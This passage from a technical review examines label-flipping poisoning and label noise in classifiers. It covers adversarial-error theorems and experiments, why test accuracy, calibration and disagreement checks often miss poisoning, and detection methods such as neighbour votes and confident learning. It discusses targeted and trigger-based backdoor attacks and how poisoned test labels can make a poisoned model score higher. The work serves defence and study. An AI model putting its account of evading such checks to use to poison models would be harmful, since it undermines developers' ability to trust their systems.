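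Real images may not fall into such tidy, single-class balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, remove both conditions. Their theorem has two classes and a correct label for every input, and it applies to any bounded region of the input space. If

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)η)) · log(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits all m training labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4. The symbols have these meanings:

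- C is the chosen region, and μ(C) is the probability that an input falls in it.
- N is the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that can cover C.
- η is the flip rate, with each label flipped independently.
- δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails.

The proof starts with whichever class has more of the probability in C. That class's inputs in C, called C₀ here, have a total probability of at least μ(C)/2, so the expected number of the m training examples that fall in C₀ is at least μ(C)m/2. If the training set is as large as required, at least μ(C)m/4 very likely do.

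Next, we cover C₀ with N balls. The training set might contain no examples from balls with very little probability, so we discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the probability in C₀. There are at most N such balls, so together they hold less than half of that probability, and the remaining balls hold at least half.

A training example from C₀ lands in a particular remaining ball and has a flipped label with probability at least η/(2N). The probability that none of the μ(C)m/4 examples does so is at most

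(1 − η/(2N))^(μ(C)m/4) ≤ e^(−ημ(C)m/(8N))

For the required m, the right-hand side is at most δ/(2N). Adding this over at most N balls gives at most δ/2, and the first step accounts for the other δ/2. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining ball contains a mislabelled example from C₀.

Any two points in the same ball are within r of each other, so all the C₀ inputs in the remaining balls are vulnerable. They make up at least half of C₀, which has at least half the probability of C. This gives the quarter in the theorem.

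In the example with 100 balls, the new, more general theorem needs about 66,000 training examples instead of 7,600, and it guarantees only that the adversarial error is at least 25%. But C can cover just part of the data. If a tenth of all inputs are so similar that a single ball covers them, about 3,000 training examples with 10% of labels flipped are enough to guarantee an adversarial error of at least 2.5%, however varied the other inputs are.

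### Adversarial error on MNIST

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect on a very simple task. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to every pixel of one or the other. They flipped some of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. Then they searched for changes of up to 64/255 per pixel, about a quarter of the brightness range, that would make the network misclassify an image.

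When the pixel noise was weak, the copies of each image were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels. Training error stayed high, but test error and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network could use the random differences between copies to fit every label. At a noise variance of 1, test error remained very close to zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error rose sharply.

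The timing of the damage also points to memorisation. By iteration 20, the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones. By iteration 160, it had fitted both, and the attack found far more adversarial examples than at iteration 20. In a two-dimensional projection of the network's last-layer features, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples.

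Sanyal and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the full MNIST dataset after giving random labels to a varying share of the images. As that share increased, adversarial error again rose sharply, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. Test accuracy did fall somewhat, so the result is evidence that adversarial error is much more sensitive to label noise than test error is, but not that test accuracy stays flat.

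Adversarial training is meant to prevent this vulnerability by training the network on inputs altered to cause errors. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST and compared ordinary training with adversarial training. The ordinary network fitted every training label. The adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels, but it still fitted most of the wrong labels. About 900 of the 9,000 randomly relabelled images would have received their correct label by chance, leaving about 8,100 with wrong labels. The adversarially trained network failed to fit at most 994 of these, or about 12%.

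Adversarial training can also prevent a network from fitting correct labels on unusual examples. On CIFAR-10, stronger adversarial training lowered a 50-layer network's accuracy on unaltered training images from 99.98% to 86.03%, and its test accuracy from 95.25% to 81.62%. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of this loss to rare kinds of image that the network no longer memorises. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports that memorising correct but atypical examples can raise accuracy while doing little for adversarial robustness.

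Adversarial error can also rise faster than ordinary error in regression, where the model predicts a number. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) reports that as a network fitted its training data more closely, ordinary prediction error rose only mildly, if at all, while adversarial error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The reported spread of the 3.042 figure is 1.213, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The experiment varied training length and did not flip any class labels.

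### What the theorem does not explain

Paleka and Sanyal acknowledge that their theorem cannot account for the MNIST results, where experiments found the effect with about 50,000 images. Each image has 784 pixels, so covering all possible images takes an enormous number of balls. For changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, they estimate that the theorem would need at least 10^784 training examples. Counting the balls exactly gives about 10^548, which is also impossible.

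Shrinking the region C to the small part of that space that real images occupy does not appear to solve the problem. Paleka and Sanyal test this idea on CIFAR-10. With a flip rate of 10%, an attack needed changes of 0.004 per pixel to reach 80% adversarial error, but with a flip rate of 70% it needed only 0.001. In a space of k dimensions, dividing the size of the change by four multiplies the number of balls by about 4^k. A sevenfold increase in the flip rate could compensate for this only if k were about 1.4, and photographs vary in far more than one or two ways.

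A stronger theorem of the same kind cannot close the gap, because some models can memorise wrong labels safely. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Paleka and Sanyal construct a model that fits 1.01^d noisy labels while its adversarial error tends to zero as d grows. As in the earlier extreme case, the model is wrong only at the mislabelled examples. In high dimensions, those examples are so far from each other and from almost every other input that a small change to an input rarely reaches one.

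The two-image experiment shows that ordinary networks behave differently. When the noise variance is 1, two noisy copies of the same image differ by about one full brightness range in a typical pixel. The chance that they differ by less than a quarter of the range in all 784 pixels is practically zero. The theorem's argument requires the attack to turn a test image into one of the mislabelled training images, so the attack could not have worked that way here. The network must have assigned the wrong class to much larger regions than memorising the wrong labels required.

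Paleka and Sanyal illustrate how fitting wrong labels could make a model vulnerable to small input changes without hurting accuracy. Suppose all real inputs lie along a horizontal line in a plane. To fit a mislabelled example, the model gives the wrong class to a tiny interval on the line and to a wide strip just above it, forming a T-shaped region. Test inputs almost never land in the interval, but a small upward change moves many of them into the strip. Paleka and Sanyal prove that models restricted to such shapes have a high adversarial error with only a modest number of examples, whereas models that can isolate each wrong label on the line do not. It is unproven whether neural networks form similar regions for the same reason, but they conjecture that networks with one hidden layer become vulnerable at realistic sample sizes.

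Adversarial error also has causes other than wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels does not make a network robust, partly because ordinary training tends to produce decision boundaries that are too simple to be robust. High adversarial error alone is therefore not a sign of poisoned labels.

### Random, chosen and human errors

Paleka and Sanyal prove that, by one measure, an attacker who chooses where to put wrong labels has only a limited advantage over random flips. They compare symmetric flips with an attacker who can add the same number of mislabelled examples anywhere in the input space. Random flips make at least half as many inputs vulnerable as the attacker does, provided that the allowed change to each input is twice as large and the training set is larger by roughly a logarithmic factor. The proof counts only inputs close to a mislabelled example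 and leaves out any other movement of the boundary, so it does not cover label-only backdoors such as FLIP.

In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks that memorised human labelling errors had a lower adversarial error than networks that memorised random ones. The human errors came from versions of the datasets in which each image's label was the majority vote of three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. Paleka and Sanyal trained 34-layer networks until these fitted all the labels, then repeated the training with random, symmetric flips at the same rates and with the original labels. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

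The likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images. A wrong label on an unusual image endangers fewer similar images than one on a typical image. Paleka and Sanyal found that the images people had mislabelled in CIFAR-10 were more atypical than average, measured by how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of training. People may also confuse different pairs of classes than random flips do, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A low adversarial error after honest annotation mistakes doesn't guarantee a low error under poisoning, because an attacker can flip the labels of typical images.

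### Measuring memorisation and boundaries

The simplest measure of memorisation is the share of mislabelled training examples for which the model predicts the recorded, wrong label. Baygorrea and Gomes show that this share can be misleading. In one experiment, they changed 40% of the labels in each digit class to the next digit. After one epoch, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images. But it also predicted the next digit for many correctly labelled images, and 19.4% of the mislabelled images would have matched their wrong label by chance. The network had learned the pattern of the flips but memorised almost no individual labels.

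They therefore also calculate how much information the model's predictions contain about the recorded labels once the correct class is known. This measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training set after training with symmetric flips. It was at most about 0.03 on test images to which they had assigned fresh wrong labels, because the network had not been trained on those labels. Both measures require the correct labels, so they suit experiments better than audits of a dataset whose errors are unknown.

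Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the decision boundary directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, starting from 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the predicted class, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also calculated how sharply the boundary curved at the points they reached. The boundary was close to the images in many directions. Adversarial training moved it further away and flattened it.

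They did not vary the labels, but they found that the training method affected boundary distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to margins. Anyone looking for label flips this way also needs a reference model for comparison, because the training method alone could have produced small margins in a suspect network.

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate the total size of the decision boundary in a region. They draw 100,000 random points, for instance from small boxes around the training images, and use a fast attack to test whether each point is within a tiny distance of the boundary. The share that passes estimates the volume of a thin layer around the boundary, which is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface area if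 the layer is thin enough.

Burfitt and colleagues varied the dropout rate, the share of a layer's units that are randomly switched off at each training step, without changing the labels. In convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, but the boundary between the classes generally grew as dropout increased. Fully connected networks followed no consistent pattern. A larger boundary therefore does not reliably indicate a worse model.

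Burfitt and colleagues found that their fast attack often fails at points far from the boundary in networks trained long past their lowest test loss, because the gradients it relies on shrink to almost nothing. Networks that have memorised wrong labels have often trained for that long. In the extreme case of a classifier that is wrong only at isolated points, the extra boundary has no surface area, so even a perfect volume measurement would miss it.

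In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) trained small networks to tell odd from even digits on 512 reduced MNIST images. They flipped 0%, 5%, 15%, 25% or 50% of the labels and kept only networks that fitted every label. They then estimated how many other parameter settings at each distance from the trained one also had a low loss. When flips mixed the labels of similar images more thoroughly, this number fell faster with distance close to the trained network. Further away, it changed only weakly with distance, at a similar rate for all flip rates. Memorising wrong labels thus leaves less room to adjust the parameters without losing the fit. However, this measurement in parameter space does not show where the decision boundary moved or which inputs changed class.

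## What a test set can and cannot register

Developers often check a newly trained model's accuracy on a clean test set and look for a problem if it is lower than expected. Whether this catches label poisoning depends on how large the drop is compared with the ordinary variation in the score, which comes partly from which examples are in the test set and partly from randomness in training.

### Sampling error

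If a model's true accuracy is A and its test set contains n randomly drawn examples, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(A(1 − A) / n)

The standard error of measured accuracy is its typical distance from the true accuracy. For a model with 95% accuracy, it is 0.69 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and 0.22 points with 10,000.

Suppose that flipped labels lower accuracy from 95% to 94.7%. A developer tests for a change at the 5% level, which means accepting a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. To detect the drop 80% of the time, the developer needs a test set large enough that 0.3 points is 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach the alarm threshold and another 0.84 to pass it four times out of five. Solving for n gives

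n = 2.8² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.003² ≈ 41,000

This assumes the developer knows the reference model's accuracy is exactly 95%. If that figure comes from a separate test set of the same size, each set needs about 85,000 examples.

Scoring both models on the same examples can greatly reduce the number needed, because only the examples that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. If these make up a share q of the test set, detecting an accuracy difference d takes about 2.8²q/d² examples. With q at 1% and d at 0.3 percentage points, that is about 8,700 examples. Only the more accurate model would be right on about 57 of them, and only the less accurate one on about 30. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, checks whether such a split is more uneven than chance would explain.

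Separately trained models often differ on far more than 1% of examples. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied Laya, a model that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle it. Symmetrically flipping 10% of the training labels changed its accuracy on 1,065 test items by −0.2 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). The width of that interval implies that one model was right and the other wrong on roughly 7% of the items. At that rate, detecting a drop of 0.3 points would take about 61,000 examples, even with both models scored on the same ones.

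### Variation between training runs

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, divide the variance in a score into a part that comes from the test examples and a part that comes from the random seed used in training. A larger test set reduces only the first part, and reducing the second requires more training runs.

The table shows how much accuracy varied when researchers retrained a model on the same labels and scored every run on the same test set. The CIFAR-10 figures in the first row are from Jordan (2023), *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, and the rest are from Knopov and Shvai. MNLI, SST-2 and RTE are language tasks on which researchers tested 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT. The last column is 2.8 times the standard deviation, which is how far a single suspect model's accuracy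 would need to drop for an 80% chance of detection if the developer already knew the average and spread of clean runs.

| Task | Runs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Drop needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully trained network | 60,000 | 94.4% | 0.15 points | 0.4 points |
| MNLI | 25 | 84.3% | 0.21 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 25 | 92.0% | 0.49 points | 1.4 points |
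| CIFAR-10, small network | 1,000 | 48.7% | 1.36 points | 3.8 points |
| RTE | 25 | 62.8% | 6.09 points | 17 points |

The last column is only approximate for the small CIFAR-10 network, because its results were skewed. Most runs were close together, but the worst was 8 points below the median. A developer who got such a run might suspect the labels when nothing was wrong with them.

For fully trained networks, much of the variation in accuracy between runs may still come from the test set. When Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The networks were almost equally accurate on new images in general, but each made different mistakes on these particular ones. A larger test set would therefore reduce this variation too. But after only four epochs of training, some networks were more accurate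 than others on new images in general.

McNemar's test compares two particular models without regard to why they differ, so it does not account for variation between training runs. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of several medical imaging tasks and network designs, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. For one design on abdominal CT scans, the first network differed significantly from 65% of the others under McNemar's test. A developer who took a significant result as a sign of poisoning would have raised a false alarm in each of those comparisons.

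Lockfisch and colleagues also checked whether the confidence intervals around the networks' error rates overlapped. Only two networks differed from the best of their group by this test, but it can miss large differences. On a breast ultrasound task with 156 test images, the best network of one design had an error rate of 9.6%, and another would have needed an error rate of 21.8% to count as different.

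A better check is to train several models on the suspect labels and several on trusted ones, then compare their average test accuracy. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.15 points, detecting a drop of 0.3 points takes about five runs on each set of labels. It takes about 42 runs on each set if the standard deviation is 0.49 points, and more than 300 if it is 1.36 points.

Failing to find a difference does not establish that accuracy is unchanged. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares versions of an image-recognition system over three training seeds. Two versions differed by only 0.03 points on average, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.8 to +1.7 points. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then testing whether the true difference is smaller. With a limit of one point,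 their method needs 33 runs per version for the small CIFAR-10 network and 636 for RTE. Dahme calls accuracy "statistically indistinguishable" from the baseline at every flip rate, but three runs per rate are weak evidence that accuracy did not change.

### A spread of eight points

Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) report an unusually large spread in test accuracy between training runs in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*. They trained a small quantum classifier, simulated on an ordinary computer, to tell denial-of-service attacks from normal network traffic. With correct labels, five runs averaged 85.5% on 500 test examples, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points. The runs fell into two groups, one near 92% and the other near 75%.

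They then relabelled 5%, 10% or 15% of the attack examples as normal traffic. At each rate, they also picked the run with the best validation score and measured its errors on each class.

| Attack labels flipped | Accuracy, five runs | Attacks missed, chosen run | False alarms, chosen run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.8% ± 8.3 | 0% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 90.2% ± 8.8 | 0% | 5.1% |
| 15% | 76.4% ± 0.8 | 38.7% | 2.8% |

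At 5% and 10%, test accuracy did not reveal the poisoning, but the chosen models also missed no attacks. Their error rates imply that they classified about 95% and 98% of the test examples correctly, compared with 92.2% for the model chosen with correct labels.

Ajmal and colleagues conclude that monitoring accuracy would reveal the corruption at 15%. But a single run scoring 76% would look like one of the less successful clean runs. The clean average suggests that about two of the five clean runs were in the lower group. If 40% of clean runs fall in that group, all five would do so only about 1% of the time. The evidence of a problem is that every corrupted run did badly, which a developer who trained only one model would not see.

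### Accuracy by class

A confusion matrix counts how many test examples of each true class the model assigned to each predicted class. It uses the same predictions as overall accuracy but keeps the classes separate. A targeted attack that makes a model classify trucks as cars therefore puts a large share of the test trucks in one cell, even if trucks are rare.

Flipping labels in one class can lower one kind of error while raising another. In the experiment by Ajmal and colleagues, the false-alarm rate fell as the flip rate rose, because the model labelled more traffic as normal. At a 15% flip rate, it missed 110 of the 284 attacks but raised only 6 false alarms. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of error, so a fall in false alarms can partly offset the increase in missed attacks.

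Symmetric flips leave less of a pattern across classes. Khan and Abusaqer also measured macro-F1, which combines missed examples and false alarms for each class, weighting every class equally. When random flips of 10% of the labels lowered the linear support vector machine's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 6.6 points, macro-F1 fell by 6.8. The damage extended beyond a few classes, so a class-by-class check would have added little.

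A confusion matrix would have exposed both Dahme's truck attack and the backdoor version, in which the relabelled trucks also carried a bright square. Dahme lists it as a check that catches only the first. A confusion matrix built from ordinary test examples does generally miss a backdoor that affects only inputs with the trigger, but Dahme's backdoored model also failed on trucks without the square.

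The main limitation is the small number of examples per class. Dahme's test set has about 39 trucks. If the reference model recognised half of them, the standard error would be 8 percentage points, and accuracy on trucks would have to drop by about 22 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A test this small can show that a model has stopped recognising trucks, but not that it has become slightly worse at recognising them.

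Testing every class separately also produces more false alarms. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. The developer can use a stricter level for each class, but then a drop must be larger to count as significant. Changing the decision threshold also changes each class's error rates, even when no labels are flipped, so the reference model needs the same threshold procedure.

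A confusion matrix also cannot show damage to a subgroup within a class unless the developer records which examples belong to that subgroup. Detecting Kulkarni and colleagues' X-ray attack, for example, would require separate error rates for pneumonia patients by age and sex.

### Log loss and calibration

Log loss can reveal changes in a model's probabilities that do not alter its predictions. In the earlier two-input example, 20% symmetric label flips left every prediction unchanged, so accuracy would not reveal the change on a test set of any size. But the flips raised the log loss by 0.22 on almost every test example, so a few dozen correctly labelled examples would be enough to detect the change that way.

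Log loss is also more sensitive than accuracy to the failure of a rare class. If a class makes up 2.7% of the test set, and the probability the model assigns to the correct label for that class falls from 0.5 to 0.01, overall log loss rises by about 0.11. That rise may stand out if log loss is usually stable between runs, but ordinary variation can hide it. A failure on a single input, or only on inputs with a backdoor trigger, will have little or no effect on average log loss.

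Routine recalibration can remove the signal that symmetric flips leave. Developers often divide all of a model's scores by one number, called the temperature, which they choose to minimise log loss on validation data. In the two-input example, symmetric flips shrank the weight but left the bias at zero, so multiplying the scores by 3.4 restores the original model exactly. Recalibrating on clean validation labels would therefore remove both the signal and the damage. Rescaling cannot undo one-sided flips, because they change the bias as well.

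A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. It doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

Calibration error measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so it can hide the effect of flipped labels. With its original labels, Laya was over-confident and had a calibration error of 7.0%. In every run with flipped labels, its average confidence fell below its accuracy. A model that went from 7 points over-confident throughout to 7 points under-confident throughout would have the same calibration error, so developers should also record the direction of the gap. Some of the change in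 Laya may have come from recalibration, because Khan and Misri set its temperature using examples from the same flipped data.

Calibration also changes for reasons unrelated to labels. When Khan and Misri trained Laya for more steps on 143 examples without flipping any labels, its calibration error rose from 6.7% to 20.6% while its accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Comparing log loss or calibration therefore requires reference models with the same training length, weight penalty and recalibration procedure.

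### Disagreement with a reference model

Disagreement between a classifier and a reference model trained on trusted labels includes every changed prediction, even when corrections and new errors cancel out in the accuracy figure. Measuring it requires no test labels, so a developer can use a large collection of unlabelled inputs. The developer also needs an estimate of how often two models trained on trusted labels would disagree with each other.

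Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured this on nine chemistry datasets. They trained models on sets drawn at random, with replacement, from the same pool of examples. Depending on the dataset, two models' accuracies differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 points, but the models disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test items. The table compares this with other measurements. None of these measurements involved flipped labels.

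| Study | Data | What differed between the models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | All sources of training randomness | About 8% |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Same starting weights, different data order | 5.7% |
| Khan and Misri | Messages | Random seed | 9.5% |
| *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* | Census and lending records | One model lacked 5% of the training data | 0.7% to 2.9% |
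| *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* | Census and lending records | One model lacked half of the training data | 4.2% to 5.8% |
| Prastalo and Jablonka | Chemistry | Resampled training data | 8.0% to 21.8% |

These values vary too much for a general rule such as "more than 10% is suspicious". The developer has to measure the baseline for the same model and recipe, changing only what also differs between the suspect and reference models. Starting both models from the same weights can lower the baseline and make an effect of the labels easier to see.

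Accuracy is sometimes more sensitive to poisoning than disagreement is. In one experiment, Khan and Misri changed 20% of the labels, each to the wrong option that clean models ranked highest. The resulting model's predictions differed from a clean model's on 13.9% of test items, compared with 9.5% between two clean models. Its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, far more than the variation among four clean runs, which all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. Accuracy gave the clearer signal because most of the changed predictions went from right to wrong. Disagreement is more useful when about as many predictions become right as become wrong.

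An attack on a small class can also be hard to see in the overall disagreement figure. If a model stops recognising a class that makes up 2.7% of the inputs, disagreement rises by at most 2.7 points from a baseline that may already be 8%. Counting the changes by direction is more informative. Between two models trained by the same recipe on the same labels, predictions should, on average, change from "truck" to "car" as often as the reverse. A large imbalance that persists over several runs suggests that something other than the random seed has changed.

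Averaging the predictions of several models may also help by lowering the baseline disagreement between retrainings. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging five models trained on different random samples of the data reduced this disagreement by 40% to 54%. Averaging models trained on the same sample with different seeds did not reliably reduce it. Prastalo and Jablonka did not test whether averaging makes flipped labels easier to detect.

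Measuring disagreement on ordinary inputs cannot detect a change in confidence that leaves every prediction the same, a backdoor whose trigger never appears in those inputs, or a boundary that has moved closer to an input without crossing it.

### Margins

Margins can show that the boundary has moved closer to test inputs without crossing them. The experiments on adversarial error suggest that margins are most likely to shrink when a network memorises randomly flipped labels. A targeted flip that moves the boundary only near one unusual input may leave every test example's margin unchanged.

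Small margins are also common in models trained on correct labels. Ajmal and colleagues compared two such models, trained with different optimisers, using the size of a model's output to approximate an example's distance from the boundary. The first model had an accuracy of 92.2% and a typical output size of 0.54, and the second had an accuracy of 86.8% and a typical output size of 0.07. Changing each input feature by 1.6% of its range made the second model miss 48.9% of the attacks it had previously detected, while the first model missed none.

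They also simulated errors in the quantum hardware. As the errors increased, average accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%, while the typical output size fell from 0.54 to 0.06. The share of detected attacks that a larger fixed change could hide rose from 33.3% to 53.3%. A developer who checked only margins might have blamed the labels for a change caused by the hardware errors.

Changing only the random seed can change margins greatly. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small change alters the prediction. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 points. The paper cites a standard deviation of 0.1 points in accuracy for 50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The comparison is only rough because the networks and tasks differ. But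 a developer would need many reference runs before treating a fall in such a measure as evidence of poisoning.

### When the test labels are wrong too

Measuring clean-test accuracy requires correct test labels. But developers often split one labelled dataset into training and test sets, so anyone who corrupts the labels before the split corrupts both.

Suppose there are two classes and each test label is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the input and the model's prediction. A correct prediction matches the recorded label if the label is correct, and a wrong prediction matches it if the label is wrong. The measured accuracy is therefore

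A(1 − ρ) + (1 − A)ρ

With a true accuracy of 95% and 10% of test labels wrong, the measured accuracy is 86%. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the fraction of wrong test labels. A true drop of 0.3 points therefore appears as 0.24, and detecting it against a known baseline takes about 164,000 examples instead of 41,000. If both models are scored on the same examples and differ in correctness on 1% of them, the number of examples needed rises from 8,700 to about 13,600.

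*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reverses this kind of calculation for any number of classes k. If every wrong class is equally likely to replace the correct one, the true accuracy is

A = (measured accuracy − ρ/(k − 1)) / (1 − ρk/(k − 1))

This requires estimating ρ but not identifying the wrong labels. The same work uses the corrected accuracy to measure calibration, since wrong test labels change a model's measured accuracy but not its confidence.

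Without that correction, log loss and calibration can favour the poisoned model. In the two-input example, suppose 20% of both the training and test labels are flipped symmetrically. The poisoned and reference models make the same predictions, so both have a measured accuracy of 79.4%. The poisoned model is 79.4% confident and appears perfectly calibrated, while the reference model, at 99%, appears badly over-confident. The poisoned model's log loss on the flipped test labels is 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the reference model.

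*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) warns that scores on noisy labels can substantially overstate a model's accuracy on clean data. This can happen when the test labels contain errors that the model learned from its training labels. Independent symmetric errors cannot explain it, because they lower the score of any model that does better than chance.

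For example, a test set of 1,000 vehicle recordings might include 30 of trucks at one intersection. Someone has relabelled all the trucks from that intersection as cars, in both the training and test data. A model trained on the correct labels classifies 27 of the 30 as trucks and three as cars. The poisoned model classifies all 30 as cars. On the other 970 recordings, which are labelled correctly, both models get 920 right.

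| | Sound model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 30 trucks | 27 | 0 |
| True accuracy | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Matches the recorded label on the 30 trucks | 3 | 30 |
| Measured accuracy | 92.3% | 95.0% |

The poisoned model scores 2.7 points higher on the test set even though it is actually 2.7 points less accurate than the unpoisoned model. A confusion matrix would mislead the developer in the same way, because it would show the unpoisoned model classifying 27 recordings labeled "car" as trucks. Comparing the two models' predictions would still show that they classify these recordings differently, but not which model was right.

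This reversal requires more than half of the affected test labels to be wrong. If a share f of a group's labels has been changed to the class that the poisoned model always predicts for that group, the sound model's measured advantage there is multiplied by 1 − 2f. If 26% of truck labels were flipped in both the training and test sets, as they were in the training data of Dahme's main experiment, the sound model would keep 48% of its advantage on trucks. A poisoned model that failed on the whole class would then lose at most 1.3 points of measured accuracy instead of 2.7.

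An unexpectedly high score can also be a warning, because a model that scores well above the share of correct test labels must be reproducing some of the label errors. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished a turn, and estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct. The best model scored 86.1%, so this was not a concern there.

The most direct protection is to have someone independent of the original source relabel a random sample of the test set. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.2% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 1,500. The new labels can also contain mistakes. In *TamilEOT*, a listener checked 197 clips and got three wrong, an error rate of about 1.5%. Errors at that rate would produce more disputes than poisoning of 0.2% of the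 test labels, so the developer would have to examine each disputed example instead of relying on the total.

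## Finding the wrong labels in the training data

Flipping a label leaves its input unchanged, so the evidence that the label is wrong stays in the training set. A recording of a truck still sounds like a truck after someone relabels it "car". Dahme's 48 flips did not show up in the accuracy score, but a person who listened to the training recordings could in principle find all 48. Checking labels can also reveal errors that affect no test example, and corrections elsewhere cannot cancel out the errors it finds.

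Few developers can check every label by hand, so they need a program to pick out the suspicious ones. The simplest method is to list the examples where the trained model's prediction differs from the recorded label or where its loss is high. This works badly once the model has fitted the wrong labels. If a network gives a truck mislabelled as a car a 99% probability of being a car, its loss on that example is 0.01, the same as on a real car classified with equal confidence. It is better to check a label with a model that the label has influenced less.

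### Neighbour votes

A neighbour vote compares each label with the labels of similar inputs. A program describes every training input by a list of features, finds the k inputs most similar to each one, and flags the example if most of them have a different label.

Of Dahme's roughly 182 trucks, 48 had the wrong label. If the features place trucks near other trucks and the program uses ten neighbours, each neighbour has a 74% chance of being labelled "truck". If the neighbours' labels are also independent, at least six of the ten are labelled "truck" for 91% of the relabelled recordings, so the vote flags about 44 of the 48. It also flags about 3 of the 134 correctly labelled trucks.

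Dahme did not try this, and real features might not separate the trucks so well. Cars outnumber trucks by 31 to 1 in these recordings. If a typical truck's neighbours were mostly cars, the vote would accept the flipped labels and flag the correct ones.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) uses the vote to replace labels, giving an example its neighbours' most common label if a large enough share of them have it. According to the paper, the most damaging flips tend to lie far from the decision boundary, where they stand out among their neighbours. The vote is less reliable near the boundary. According to *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021), it tends to fail when the true class is only slightly more likely than a wrong one, because chance can then reverse the majority in a small sample.

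Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, add a second check. They train a classifier on the examples that look clean, use it to examine the suspicious ones, and retrain it as more examples pass. This can still fail if someone relabels every truck from one intersection and those recordings resemble one another. Each mislabelled truck then has neighbours with the same wrong label, so it can look clean, and a classifier trained on these examples would learn the same mistake.

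### Confident learning

To find wrong labels, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start by splitting the training set into parts. For each part, they train a model on the other parts and record the probability it gives to every class for each held-out example. The model cannot have memorised the labels of these examples because it did not train on them.

The method then sets each class's threshold to the average probability of that class among the examples labelled with it. If an example's probability for a class reaches that class's threshold, the method counts the example as probably belonging to that class. If several classes qualify, it picks the most probable one. An example whose probable class differs from its label is a suspected error.

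The thresholds help with rare classes. Suppose the average is 0.9 for recordings labelled "car" and 0.4 for those labelled "truck". A recording labelled "car" has a probability of 0.55 for "car" and 0.45 for "truck". The most probable class matches the label, but only "truck" reaches its threshold, so the method flags the recording as a possible mislabelled truck.

Suppose the earlier example, with inputs at −1 and +1, has 10,000 training examples, half at each input, and 20% of class 1 labels are flipped. The logistic regression model keeps its 99% accuracy. With perfect probability estimates, confident learning flags 1,080 examples, including 990 of the 1,000 flips. It still finds 99% of the flips when 60% of class 1 labels are flipped. At that rate, most labels at +1 would be 0, so a neighbour vote would miss nearly all the flips there and flag the remaining correct labels.

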